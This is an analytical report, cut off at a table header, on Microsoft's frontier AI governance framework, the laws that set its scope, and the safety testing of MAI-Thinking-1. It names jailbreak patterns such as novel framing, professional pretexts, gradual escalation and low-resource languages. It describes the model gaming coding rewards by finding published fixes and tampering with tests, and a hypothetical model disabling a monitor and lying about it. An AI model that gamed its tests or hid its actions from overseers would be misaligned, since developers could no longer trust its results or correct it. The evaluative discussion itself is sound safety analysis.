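Microsoft published the second version of its Frontier Governance Framework in February 2026. Under this version, Microsoft tracks five dangerous capabilities instead of three and uses laws in the European Union, California and New York to decide which models to screen. The new version gives more detail on risk modelling and outside evaluators, but it sets no risk levels for the two added capabilities. In September 2026 Microsoft announced a rebuilt Responsible AI Standard, which directs teams working on frontier models to the framework's requirements.

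### What changed between the two versions

Much of the framework is the same. Microsoft kept the six general capabilities in the first screen, the risk levels for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy, the ratings before and after safeguards, and the promise to pause. The Executive Officers or their delegates still decide on releases. These are the main differences:

| Subject | February 2025 | February 2026 |
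|---|---|---|
| Tracked capabilities | Weapons, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | The same three, plus loss of control and harmful manipulation |
| Models in the first screen | Those that Microsoft builds for, or expects to have, frontier capabilities, and any with over 10^26 FLOP of pre-training | Those in scope for frontier model requirements under applicable laws |
| Fine-tuned models | No separate rule | Screened if fine-tuning takes more than one third of the base model's compute |
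| Timing of the first screen | During and after pre-training, before deployment, then at least every six months | The same, plus a screen after post-training |
| Condition for the deeper assessment | "Frontier capabilities", with a definition | "Frontier capabilities", with no definition |
| Repeat of the deeper assessment | At least every six months | After material changes to a deployed model's risk profile |
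| Risk modelling | A brief mention of threat models | Scenarios, attackers, technical bottlenecks, likelihood and severity |
| Outside evaluators | Take part "as appropriate" | Test the model or review Microsoft's tests; staff independent of the developers decide on their involvement |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | An example of monitoring after release | No mention |
| Serious incidents | Channels for reports, and fixes as appropriate | Also investigations, reports to regulators and customers as appropriate, and reviews afterwards |
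| Protection of unreleased weights | RAND's report among the sources of best practice | Also RAND's security levels as a benchmark, with no target level |
| Review of the framework | Every six months | At least every twelve months |
| Publication of changes | At the time of adoption, "where appropriate" | Within 30 days of adoption for material revisions |

Microsoft describes the new version in its change log as a yearly update that follows the completion of the EU's Code of Practice and the two state laws.

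### Which models the laws cover

The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains the two compute thresholds in the EU's AI Act. A model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP usually counts as general-purpose if it can generate language, images or video. Its developer has to document it, summarise the training data and have a copyright policy. Above 10^25 FLOP, the law presumes that the model is as capable as the most advanced ones, and the developer also has to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. Microsoft's phrase "frontier model requirements" most naturally refers to the requirements above this higher threshold.

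California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) bases a company's duties on both compute and revenue. The compute threshold is 10^26 FLOP, according to the copy of the law in AGORA, an archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A company above that threshold has the full set of duties if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York amended its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act to follow California's law closely. The amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

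| Law | Compute test | Revenue test | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP | None | Duties from 2 August 2025, fines from 2 August 2026; models already on the market by August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 |
| California's TFAIA | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year for the full duties | Enacted 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10^26 FLOP | More than $500 million a year | In force from 1 January 2027 |

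The new scope covers more large models. Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, well below Microsoft's old compute trigger, but Microsoft now has to screen such a model if it offers it in Europe. The old trigger also counted only pre-training, whereas California includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). A developer that uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning therefore crosses California's threshold.

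The scope is narrower for small, efficient models because Microsoft no longer promises to screen every model it expects to have frontier capabilities. The European Commission can designate a smaller model as equivalent to the most advanced ones, but it would first have to find out about the model. This gap will matter more as training becomes more efficient, unless the thresholds are lowered. The Commission must adjust its threshold when technology requires it, and a California agency must recommend updates every year from 2027. Microsoft could have added the legal tests and kept its own with little extra effort.

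The framework's scope can now also shrink if the law's scope does. A developer can argue to the European Commission that a model above 10^25 FLOP lacks the capabilities the law presumes it has. If the Commission agrees, the model loses its special status in Europe, and Microsoft may no longer have to screen it. A federal ban on state AI laws, of the kind Microsoft's lobbyists reportedly sought, would remove California and New York from the list of jurisdictions whose laws determine the framework's scope.

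### What the laws oblige Microsoft to do

The framework began as a voluntary promise, but California requires a large frontier developer to publish such a framework and comply with it. The developer also may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith. Violations carry civil penalties. Microsoft easily meets the revenue test, so the law binds it in full only if it has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. Breaking its own framework could then also break Californian law.

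Microsoft signed the EU's Code of Practice. Companies that don't sign have to convince the European Commission that their own methods are adequate. For the first year, until 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office also assumed good faith from signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment.

Microsoft says it was among the first companies to release a general-purpose model under the Code. It published a model card and a summary of the training data for the model, an image generator called MAI-Image-1. These transparency duties apply to all general-purpose models, so meeting them is little evidence of how Microsoft would handle the safety duties for a model above 10^25 FLOP.

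### The one-third rule for fine-tuning

Microsoft also screens a model, whether its own or another company's, after fine-tuning that takes more than one third of the base model's compute. Suppose a team at Microsoft starts with an open-weight model that has 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, training it took:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

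One third of the base model's training compute is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Each token of further training takes 4.2 × 10^11 FLOP, so the team would have to fine-tune the model on more than five trillion tokens before Microsoft's rule applied. A fine-tuning run on ten billion tokens would use less than 0.07 per cent of the base model's compute.

If another company has not disclosed the base model's compute, Microsoft uses a default of one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For the 70-billion-parameter model, that corresponds to about 7.9 trillion tokens. The default is much stricter for a very large model. If training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, one third would be 10^26, thirty times the default.

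Both numbers match EU guidelines. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the fallback for unknown compute. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the EU's rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. Under the guidelines, further training by the original developer never creates a new model. Microsoft goes beyond the EU by applying the one-third rule to its own models too.

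However, the EU wrote the rule to decide when a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's legal duties, and set the fraction high so that most fine-tuning would not trigger them. The rule is therefore a poor test of whether a modification makes a model dangerous. Fine-tuning on ten billion tokens of virology papers could make a model considerably more useful to someone trying to grow a virus, which is why Microsoft's elicitation includes fine-tuning.

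Microsoft partly deals with this elsewhere in the framework by repeating the deeper assessment after "significant fine-tuning" that might affect a tracked capability, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning uses. But this applies only to models that have already had a deeper assessment, and the team's open-weight model has not had one.

### Risk models and outside evaluators

The new version explains how Microsoft prepares its tests. For each tracked capability, staff develop specific scenarios with advice from outside experts. They consider who might attack, how a model could help, how likely the attack is and how much damage it could do. They also look for technical bottlenecks, which are difficult steps that an attack needs to succeed. In a biological attack, one bottleneck might be keeping the agent alive long enough to spread it.

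Microsoft uses the bottlenecks in the first screen. If a model can't help with an essential step, Microsoft can rule out that scenario early, which ties the screen more closely to the actual dangers than general benchmarks do. But Microsoft describes using bottlenecks only to rule scenarios out. It has no rule for sending a model to the deeper assessment when the model is good at a bottleneck but mediocre at everything else.

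The condition for a deeper assessment is now harder to check because Microsoft kept the phrase "frontier capabilities" but deleted its definition. Assessors can choose whether to send Birch, the hypothetical model that only equalled Cedar, to the deeper assessment, and outsiders have no written test for judging that choice.

The rules on outside evaluators are clearer. Experts inside Microsoft who are independent of the development team decide whether to involve outsiders, so Cedar's developers could not avoid them or choose friendly ones. The outsiders may get access to the model to run their own tests, or they may only review Microsoft's results. A reviewer can spot a badly designed test but is less likely to find a danger that nobody tested for. "Where applicable", Microsoft will disclose how far outsiders took part, and California requires large developers to summarise this for each new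 frontier model. The disclosure will be most useful if Microsoft specifies whether the outsiders ran tests or only reviewed results.

### When Microsoft assesses a model again

Microsoft now repeats the deeper assessment when a deployed model's risk profile materially changes, for example because customers can now fine-tune it, instead of every six months. Repeating a trial with dozens of testers on an unchanged model may well waste effort, and Microsoft says the new timing follows emerging industry standards.

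An unchanged model can become more dangerous when someone publishes a new jailbreak or builds better software for running it as an agent. The six-monthly first screen should detect some of this, but it measures general abilities, so it could easily miss a new way to get help with nerve agents. Microsoft might treat a new jailbreak as a change in the risk profile, though both of its examples of such a change concern fine-tuning. A fixed date for reassessment, even once a year, would have been a useful safeguard.

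The new schedule for reviewing the framework itself matches California's minimum of once a year. California also gives companies 30 days to publish a material change, but they must also publish a justification, which Microsoft does not promise in the framework. In the change log, Microsoft gives reasons for the new scope and timing but not for removing the definition of frontier capabilities, unless it counts that among its "other edits and additions for clarity and transparency".

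It also doesn't mention the removal of automated chain-of-thought monitoring. The first version described this monitoring only as something Microsoft used "as appropriate", so the deletion breaks no firm promise and doesn't show that the monitoring has stopped. The removal is still odd in a revision that adds loss of control, because a model's written reasoning is one of the few places where a plan to deceive people might be visible. Legal caution could explain it, since a company that has to comply with its own framework has a reason to remove any practice it doesn't want a regulator to ask about. If so, the law raised the minimum requirements but also discouraged Microsoft from promising more.

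The new text on incidents is an improvement. Microsoft commits to investigate serious incidents, report them to regulators and affected customers as appropriate, and review what went wrong. The text sets no deadlines, but California requires a report within 15 days of discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

### Two capabilities without levels

Microsoft defines loss of control as a model's ability to undermine human control, for example through deception, so that people can no longer reliably direct it, modify it or shut it down. Harmful manipulation is the ability to "strategically distort human behavior or beliefs at scale". Under the EU's Code, developers of the most advanced models have to assess both risks, and California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that evades its developer's control.

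The framework's appendix sets no risk levels for either capability. Microsoft writes only that it is researching how to address them, how to test for them before deployment, and which risks to accept.

Suppose Cedar turns off a monitoring program in two out of 100 test runs, then reports that the program crashed. One assessor might rate it low for loss of control because the behaviour is rare, while another might rate it high because Cedar hid what it had done. The framework gives no basis for choosing between these ratings, yet Cedar needs a rating for every tracked capability before Microsoft can release it.

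For these two capabilities, tracking means Microsoft looks for signs of them, models the risks and develops tests. Microsoft can also pause development over a risk it can't sufficiently reduce, since its promise to do so doesn't depend on a risk level. But no particular finding obliges it to act. The first screen is also unlikely to detect either capability, because persuasion and deception are not among the six general capabilities it covers.

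Microsoft has a reasonable excuse for not setting levels yet. Its 2026 transparency report describes research in which reasoning models changed their behaviour when they detected an evaluation. They were more likely to comply with harmful requests that testers framed as hypothetical or free of consequences. A model that behaves well only because it recognises the test could get a falsely reassuring rating for loss of control, and firm levels would make that rating look more reliable than it is.

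But a company can describe a dangerous level of capability before anyone has a good test for it, as Microsoft did for advanced autonomy in 2025. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a critical capability level for harmful manipulation five months before Microsoft's revision. It covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings. This description is also open to interpretation, but assessors can compare a model with it. Microsoft could have published provisional levels and marked them as uncertain.

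Microsoft prohibits customers from using its generative AI services to manipulate people. That rule is aimed at people such as scammers and would not apply to a chatbot that, like Sydney, starts manipulating a user unprompted.

### The rebuilt Standard

Microsoft announced the new Responsible AI Standard on 2 September 2026, as Mitchell (2026) reported in *Microsoft revamps responsible AI rules amid agentic risks*. More than 80 employees from over 30 teams helped develop it, and the company analysed more than 100 enacted and proposed laws. The 2022 version consisted of 17 goals for AI systems. The new one has separate chapters for developing and deploying AI, and its Developer Chapter has different requirements for models, platform services and applications.

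Each of these three layers has core requirements that always apply and scenario requirements that apply only in particular cases, such as frontier models, AI agents or emotionally sensitive conversations. *Responsible AI in 2026* (2026), the post that introduced the Standard, gives the example of systems with the most significant cyber capabilities, to which Microsoft applies some of its strictest measures.

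If Cedar were a real model, several teams would use different parts of the Standard:

- The team training Cedar would follow the core requirements for models and the scenario requirements for frontier models.
- The team offering Cedar to customers through Foundry would follow the requirements for platform services.
- A team building a hospital scheduling tool on Cedar would follow the requirements for applications, and would still have to report the tool for a Sensitive Uses review.
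- A human resources team buying a recruitment tool from another company would follow the Deployer Chapter.

The new Deployer Chapter covers AI applications from other companies, whether Microsoft's employees use them or the public encounters them on a Microsoft website. For example, a human resources team that wanted to use another company's recruitment tool would first study the developer's documentation and check whether the tool is a Restricted Use, in which case the team could not proceed, or a Sensitive Use, which needs a review. The team would then assess how the tool could fail or be misused, record the remaining risks and its reasons for going ahead, and make sure trained staff could override or stop the tool. After the launch, it would monitor the tool, keep a plan for incidents and tell users about the tool's limits.

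Frontier teams reach the framework through the Developer Chapter. The first core requirement in every layer is to "know" the technology, including whether its capabilities or uses call for extra assessment. Cedar's team would identify it as a frontier model at this step, and the scenario requirements would then give the team the same duties as the framework. In 2025 the framework was a separate policy that a team might overlook, but every team has to use the Standard. Microsoft says the new Standard integrates policies that used to stand alone.

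There is still a gap for models from other companies. The Deployer Chapter covers applications, and Microsoft writes that its framework "governs first party frontier model development". If Microsoft built a new chatbot on an unmodified OpenAI model, as it did with Bing Chat, the chatbot would have to meet the Standard's requirements for applications. But the framework would not require Microsoft to test whether the model could help with weapons or cyberattacks. The joint safety board with OpenAI was responsible for reviewing such models, but it may no longer exist.

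The Sensitive Interactions Policy, one of the new scenario policies, responds to Sydney much more directly than the framework's entry on manipulation does. It applies to open-ended conversations and to systems that remember and adapt to a user across sessions. It requires teams to prevent the AI from acting like a person and to set limits that help users avoid becoming emotionally entangled with it, with stronger protection for young people.

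Outsiders will find it harder to judge how strict the new Standard is. Microsoft released the full text of the 2022 version, but its descriptions of the new one only summarise the requirements. They don't show, for example, whether a team that builds a lending tool still has to set a maximum difference between demographic groups. Microsoft plans to update the requirements regularly, so outsiders need the text to see whether a change has loosened them.

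### Whether Microsoft's policy changed

The change log attached to the framework lists two added capabilities, a new scope, a new definition of substantial fine-tuning and new timing for the deeper assessment. These rules determine which models Microsoft tests, for what and how often, so the changes are hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement in its 2026 transparency report that they "do not reflect shifts in operational policy". Microsoft presents them there as a clearer account of how it tracks risks, works with outside evaluators and handles internal reports.

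Microsoft's statement could still be true if its practice had changed before the text did. Its staff may already have been studying manipulation. They may also have been repeating deeper assessments only after material changes, but then Microsoft would have stopped following its published rule without telling anyone. It is also possible that no model had ever reached the deeper assessment, in which case changing its timing would have been a change of policy with no practical effect.

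The statement is most believable for risk modelling and outside evaluation, where the new text may well describe what Microsoft was already doing. The change log is a better guide to the scope and timing of assessments. It is also more useful for checking Microsoft's compliance, because Californian law holds a covered developer to its published framework, regardless of what the developer says about its operational policy.

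Microsoft's September 2026 transparency report still linked to the February 2026 version. Under its own schedule, Microsoft must discuss possible improvements again by February 2027.

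## Microsoft's own models, from Phi to MAI

Microsoft's two main families of language models are the small Phi models and the larger MAI models, which are trained by Microsoft AI, the division led by Mustafa Suleyman. MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model Microsoft introduced in June 2026, is the most informative case for the framework. Its known training compute is below the thresholds in both versions of the framework, though the total may be close to the threshold in the European version. Microsoft AI has published detailed results on how the model handles harmful requests, but no risk rating with them, and it excluded tests of dangerous capabilities from the independent red teaming.

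### Phi and the break-fix cycle

Anyone can download the weights of the Phi models. The smallest Phi-3 model, from April 2024, has 3.8 billion parameters and can run on a phone. Phi-4, from December 2024, has 14 billion parameters and was trained on about ten trillion tokens, so training it took roughly 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. That is less than a hundredth of the compute trigger in the 2025 framework, and less than a tenth of the EU threshold that Microsoft has relied on since 2026.

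In a 2024 paper on Phi-3's safety training, Microsoft's researchers describe a "break-fix" cycle, which they repeated several times:

1. They collected harmful requests and wrote or selected good replies to them.
2. They trained the model to imitate good replies, and then to prefer the better of two replies.
3. They ran benchmarks for harmful content and other failures.
4. The AI Red Team attacked the model. Its testers played both an ordinary user who simply asks for something harmful and a moderately skilled attacker who knows the common jailbreaks.
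5. They identified the remaining weaknesses and collected new training examples to fix them.

Phi-3's results improved over the rounds on a wide range of benchmarks. The red team then spent two weeks running similar tests on Phi-4. They found that it behaved much like Phi-3 and also showed several risky behaviours, which the developers then removed through further training.

The cycle works well at reducing harmful replies, but it doesn't measure uplift, and its effects may not last because anyone who downloads Phi can train the refusals away. These limits are probably acceptable for models this small, because Phi adds little to what an attacker can already do with much larger open-weight models.

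However, compute understates what a Phi model can learn, because larger OpenAI models generated much of Phi-4's training text and the estimate for Phi-4 leaves out the compute that went into those models. Small models can also do more than chat. Microsoft describes Fara-7B, which is also open-weight, as its first small model designed specifically to operate a computer.

Microsoft makes its disclosures for these models under rules other than the framework. For example, it published a summary of Phi-4-Reasoning's training data before a California law on training data took effect.

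### MAI-1-preview

Microsoft AI released MAI-1-preview, its first large language model trained entirely in-house, in August 2025. People could try it on LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots, and Microsoft gave some testers direct access. Microsoft said it trained the model on about 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips. The announcement did not include the number of parameters or tokens, the length of the training run or any safety results.

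The number of chips gives only a rough estimate of training compute. At 40 per cent of its top speed, an H100 performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second, so 15,000 of them would reach 10^25 FLOP in 19 days and 10^26 in a little over six months. The model therefore probably stayed below the 2025 framework's compute trigger.

The framework's other two conditions were that the team was aiming for frontier capabilities or that Microsoft expected the model to have them. Outsiders could not determine either from the announcement, so they could not tell whether Microsoft had screened the model and found nothing or had decided it didn't need screening.

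### How much compute MAI-Thinking-1 took

Microsoft disclosed far more about its next language model. The technical report, Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, runs to more than 100 pages and contains the inputs for a proper estimate. The model has nearly a trillion parameters but is a "mixture of experts", which means that it uses only some of them, about 35 billion, for each token. Those active parameters are the ones that count in the usual rule of thumb. Pre-training used 30 trillion tokens:

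6 × (3.5 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

The hardware figures lead to nearly the same result. Pre-training ran on about 8,200 Nvidia GB200 chips and lost 51 hours, or 10 per cent of the time, to interruptions and slowdowns. That implies about 460 productive hours. If each chip ran at 20 per cent of its top speed, the rate Microsoft AI gives for its final configuration, the total would be about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP.

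In "mid-training", the team trained the model on another 3.55 trillion tokens, with more emphasis on science, mathematics and code, and extended the length of text it can handle. This brings the total training compute to about 7 × 10^24 floating-point operations.

The team then used reinforcement learning to teach the model to reason, write software and respond safely. It has not published the compute for this stage, but its settings allow a rough estimate. Each training batch contained 7,040 sequences. If every sequence were 128,000 tokens, the maximum reply length, one step would take about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP, and generating the replies would add about a third. Ten thousand such steps would bring the total to roughly 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the EU's threshold of 10^25.

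The real figure could be lower, because the team started with much shorter replies. It could also be higher, because a strict count might include some of the team's other work. The team trained three specialist models and combined them, discarded many replies that were too easy or too hard to learn from, and restarted runs that had collapsed. It also used reasoning from earlier runs, some of them on older base models, to teach later ones.

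### Whether the framework applied

Microsoft introduced MAI-Thinking-1 after the 2026 revision of its framework, which covers models that fall under frontier laws. Before reinforcement learning, the model's training had used about 7 per cent of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and no plausible amount of later training would bring it to that level. The model probably did not cross the EU's threshold either, but that depends on how much compute reinforcement learning used, which Microsoft has not published. If it stayed below both thresholds, the revised framework did not require Microsoft to screen it.

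Some of the training may have taken place under the 2025 version, since the model's training data runs to July 2025. That version had the same compute trigger of 10^26, but it also required a team to screen a model if the team was optimising it for frontier capabilities. The team worked on mathematics, science, software engineering, tool use and long documents, which cover most of the framework's six general capabilities. Microsoft AI also describes its software training as what it takes to train "a frontier model". On a plain reading, the team should have screened the model.

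The screen would probably have ended there, without a deeper assessment, because MAI-Thinking-1 clearly trails the frontier and so had no "frontier capabilities" under the 2025 definition. Microsoft AI compares it with other companies' models on eight benchmarks for science, mathematics and coding, and it loses to at least one competitor on each. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 84.2 per cent, compared with 92.8 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which tests work at a computer's command line, it scored 46.0 and GPT-5.4 scored 75.1.

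Microsoft AI's next model may well exceed the EU's compute threshold. The company's previous generation included a model with 23 billion active parameters, also trained on 30 trillion tokens. MAI-Thinking-1 used about one and a half times as much compute as that model. Another increase of that size would put the next model at about 1.1 × 10^25 floating-point operations before any reinforcement learning. Microsoft AI says it plans to work at larger scales.

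### How Microsoft AI trained the model to be safe

Microsoft AI defines safety as giving helpful responses that comply with company policy, and cites the 2022 Responsible AI Standard. The technical report's safety sections do not mention the Frontier Governance Framework.

The team counted it as a defect when the model complied with a request it should refuse or refused one it should answer. The training examples included harmful prompts and "borderline" ones, which touch on a sensitive subject but have an acceptable answer. During reinforcement learning, automated judges checked each reply against the policies. A reply that broke a policy got the lowest possible reward, however well written it was.

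The team had a good reason for this strict rule. It had also trained a model to predict which replies people would prefer, on a scale up to 5. In one audit, 87.8 per cent of the replies that violated policy still scored 3 or more. If the team had simply averaged the two scores, the model being trained could have learned to give harmful answers as long as they were polished.

In the coding part of the training, the model had to fix real software faults. Microsoft AI found three ways the model could earn the reward without fixing them: it could look up the published solution online, search the project's history for it, or tamper with the tests. The team restricted internet access, removed the later history and restored the test files before grading. It also used other models to check for further cheating.

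This kind of behaviour is relevant to loss of control, a capability for which the framework has no risk levels. An assessor rating the model for loss of control would want to know how often it cheated and whether it hid this in its reasoning. The cheating isn't evidence that the model would resist its developers, because a model can look for the easiest way to pass a test without having that aim.

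### What the safety tests found

On an internal benchmark, the team compared MAI-Thinking-1 with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 in eight areas, including weapons, cyber harm and self-harm. It measured how often each model handled dangerous requests safely and how often it helped with harmless ones. MAI-Thinking-1 did better in five of the eight areas, with some of its largest gains on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear subjects.

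The team also built about 9,500 jailbreak prompts from 2,500 harmful scenarios. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded against each model:

| Type of attack | MAI-Thinking-1 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simple change to the request | 4.4 | 7.0 | 3.0 | 5.7 |
| Several changes combined | 17.6 | 13.9 | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Attacks that adapt or continue over several turns | 26.8 | 32.3 | 25.1 | 26.4 |

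The model's results are level with its competitors'. The comparison may be slightly unfair to the model, because the other companies' results include the filters on their services. But more than a quarter of the adaptive attacks succeeded.

Human red teamers at Microsoft AI also tested the model in 15 rounds during development, covering more than 2,170 scenarios in 25 policy areas. They found six patterns that repeatedly worked, such as presenting a harmful request as part of a novel, claiming to be a professional, or starting innocently and escalating. After retraining, the success rate of attacks in the priority areas fell by about 22 per cent overall, with falls of about 44 per cent for jailbreaks and 20 per cent for attacks involving mental health. Microsoft AI gives only these relative reductions, so a fall of 20 per cent could mean that successful attacks fell from 50 in 100 to 40,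 or from 5 to 4.

Each scenario lasted 5 to 10 turns. This is better than testing single questions, but Microsoft had first linked Bing Chat's strange behaviour to sessions of 15 or more. A model that starts behaving strangely only late in a conversation could pass every scenario.

Microsoft's central AI Red Team and outside firms tested the model separately and found weaknesses the internal team had missed. Automated attacks that refined their prompts after each failure succeeded too often. The model also gave answers in Yoruba, Telugu, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer and Malay that it reliably refused to give in English. The developers added training data for both problems. They report a large improvement against the automated attacks but say that less common languages still need work. The internal team had worked mainly in English, so these findings are a good argument for using independent testers.

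### A release bar that moves

Every release candidate had to pass a fixed set of safety evaluations without doing worse than the last accepted version. The team plotted the versions it had trained in that cycle by safety, unnecessary refusals and quality, and found the point where further gains in safety worsened the other two too much. It then set the pass mark at a fixed percentile along that curve rather than at an absolute score.

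Microsoft AI argues that a moving bar reflects what is currently achievable, whereas a fixed one goes out of date. This is sensible for ordinary harms, because a team can't eliminate every offensive reply, and a bar that rises with the team's methods keeps up the pressure to improve. The rule against getting worse also keeps the bar from dropping.

The framework needs a different kind of threshold, because the level of risk that a company considers intolerable under the Seoul commitments can't depend on how well its training went. Suppose every version of a future model gave substantial help with a nerve agent in a quarter of adaptive attacks. The best version could meet a threshold based on what the team had achieved, even though none would be safe to release.

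### Tests of dangerous capabilities

In its account of the independent red teaming, Microsoft AI lists structured tests of dangerous capabilities and uplift as "out of scope for this release" and doesn't say whether anyone ran them elsewhere. The published results on weapons therefore cover what the model will discuss, not how much it could help. The cybersecurity benchmarks measure whether the model writes insecure code by accident, so a model could do well on them and still be good at breaking into networks.

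There is a reasonable case for skipping the uplift tests, because the model probably adds little to what attackers already have. DeepSeek V4, one of the competitors that outscore it, has weights that anyone can download.

But this argument relies on general benchmarks, and even a short quiz on the specific dangers would have been better evidence. Microsoft also hasn't said in these documents whether MAI-Thinking-1 is capable enough to be covered by the company's July 2023 promise of outside testing for dangerous capabilities.

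The tests also fit poorly with the key risks that Microsoft names for this model in its 2026 transparency report: harmful content, agentic risks and cyber misuse. The internal red teamers did not test the model while it was using tools. The independent testers covered code and cyber misuse, but Microsoft AI has not published figures for that work. The evidence is thinnest on agentic coding, one of the model's main selling points.

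### The model card and the preview

Customers are more likely to read a model card than a technical report, but Microsoft AI's *MAI-thinking-1 model card* refers them to the technical report for the safety evaluations. Six of the card's fields contain only a notice that "the provider has not supplied this information", although Microsoft is itself the provider. These fields are training time, output formats, supported languages, additional assets, the acceptable use policy and the public summary of the training data.

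The missing list of languages matters more than the missing statement that the model produces text, which a developer can easily discover. The independent testers had found that safety varied by language, and a company building a service in Khmer would want to know whether the list includes it. The EU also requires Microsoft to publish a data summary if it puts MAI-Thinking-1 on the European market, because the model's training compute is far above the level at which the EU treats a language model as general-purpose. Microsoft had already published one for MAI-Image-1.

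The card dates from a private preview, when customers had to request access through a form. This limited release resembles the staged release in the framework, and it gave Microsoft a chance to learn from a smaller group. The public preview followed in August, when the company updated its launch post, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1* (Microsoft AI, 2026). The update contains no safety findings from the private preview.

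The card, the launch post and the safety sections of the technical report do not give the model a rating of low, medium, high or critical. If the model was outside the framework's scope, Microsoft broke no promise by leaving the rating out. But one sentence giving the total training compute and the conclusion that the framework did not apply would have let outsiders check the decision.

### Humanist superintelligence

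Microsoft AI presents MAI-Thinking-1 as a step towards "humanist superintelligence", which it defines as advanced AI "designed to serve people and organizations, not to replace them". It adds that its models must remain under human control. Suleyman introduced the idea in an essay in November 2025, when he set up a team to pursue it. He favoured systems that solve particular problems, for instance in medicine or clean energy, over an unlimited, highly autonomous system.

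The idea has had some influence on how the model behaves. In the launch post, Microsoft AI argues that a model that refuses legitimate requests in the name of safety is not truly serving people, so the team trained the model to avoid unnecessary refusals. It is less clear how the idea limits what the company builds. MAI-Thinking-1 is a general-purpose model trained to work through long tasks with tools.

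In December 2025, Suleyman also told Bloomberg that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that had the potential to run away from human control. Most technology executives have not made a statement this strong, and Suleyman runs the division, so it could influence researchers deciding whether to raise a concern.

Suleyman's statement, though, includes no test for when to stop work and names no one to make that decision. A model that searches a project's history for the answer to its assignment is evading its developers' intentions in a small way, and nobody would stop work over that. A model that copied itself to another company's servers would presumably justify stopping. Most of the difficult decisions would fall between these two cases, and the statement gives no help with them.

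The framework, with its promise to pause, is the more binding document because Microsoft has adopted it as policy. Microsoft could easily have added Suleyman's condition to it by describing a few kinds of behaviour that would halt development, such as disabling oversight and concealing it, and saying who decides.

### A model built for cybersecurity

Microsoft AI has also introduced MAI Cyber 1 Flash, which runs inside MDASH, a scanning system in Microsoft Defender that combines several models and agents. The model is a hard case for the framework because defenders need to find unknown flaws before attackers do, but finding such flaws is also one of the framework's examples of help that could justify a high cyber rating.

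The rating depends on who is using the model. If customers can use it only through Microsoft's scanner, and only on their own systems, it gives an attacker of modest skill very little help. But someone who stole the weights could use the model without the scanner, so assessors would have to test the model outside the scanner, with good hacking tools attached, as well as testing the product.

These steps apply only if the model enters the process, and a specialised model could easily fall short of the revised compute threshold. Other companies usually use "Flash" for a smaller, faster version of a model. If Microsoft uses the name the same way, this model is probably well below 10^25 FLOP and outside the framework's scope, even though Microsoft wrote the framework partly to prevent cyberattacks.

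The rebuilt Responsible AI Standard has unpublished rules for systems with strong cyber capabilities, which may cover the gap. For a model like this, a short statement of its cyber rating and who can use it would be more useful than another set of jailbreak results.

### Models that Microsoft adapts

Microsoft AI is also adapting its models for GitHub Copilot and Excel. Under the framework's one-third rule for fine-tuning, a base model like the one behind MAI-Thinking-1 would need screening only after about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP of further training, or more than ten trillion tokens, which is far more than tuning a model for spreadsheets would take.

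The same rule applies to models from OpenAI and other companies. To reach the default threshold for models whose compute is undisclosed, a team would have to use more than half as much compute to adapt an OpenAI model as Microsoft AI used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. If the base model's compute were known to be 10^26 FLOP, the team would need about five times the compute used to pre-train MAI-Thinking-1. In practice, the framework hardly applies to other companies' models.

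For most adaptations this does little harm, because the original developer has usually tested the model and the changes are minor. It is a weakness when Microsoft adds a dangerous skill that the developer did not test for. If a security team fine-tuned an OpenAI model on thousands of examples of working attacks, OpenAI would have tested only the model as it was before the change, and Microsoft's framework would not require new tests.

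## The annual Responsible AI Transparency Reports

Microsoft promised in July 2023 to publish a yearly report on how it governs AI. It has since published three editions of its Responsible AI Transparency Report, in May 2024, June 2025 and September 2026. They contain counts of product reviews, staff training and published documents, along with case studies of products that went through review. The accounts of release decisions in the two later editions don't disclose how many releases reviewers refused or delayed, or include any ratings under the Frontier Governance Framework.

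### From the first edition to the third

Microsoft has kept the promise so far, with one edition in each calendar year, though the interval grew from 13 months to 15.

The first edition came out nine months before the framework. The second edition presents the framework as one of several new policies for models, but is mostly about generative AI in general. It follows four functions from NIST's risk framework, which are govern (set the rules), map (identify risks), measure (test for them) and manage (reduce them).

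The third edition arranges its case studies on releases by the three layers of the rebuilt Standard and adds a chapter on the AI that Microsoft's own staff use. The human resources department, for example, uses Copilot to draft answers to employees' questions, and an adviser has to review and finalise each answer.

### What the figures count

Since the first edition predates the framework, this table compares the two later ones.

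| Disclosure | 2025 edition | 2026 edition | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|
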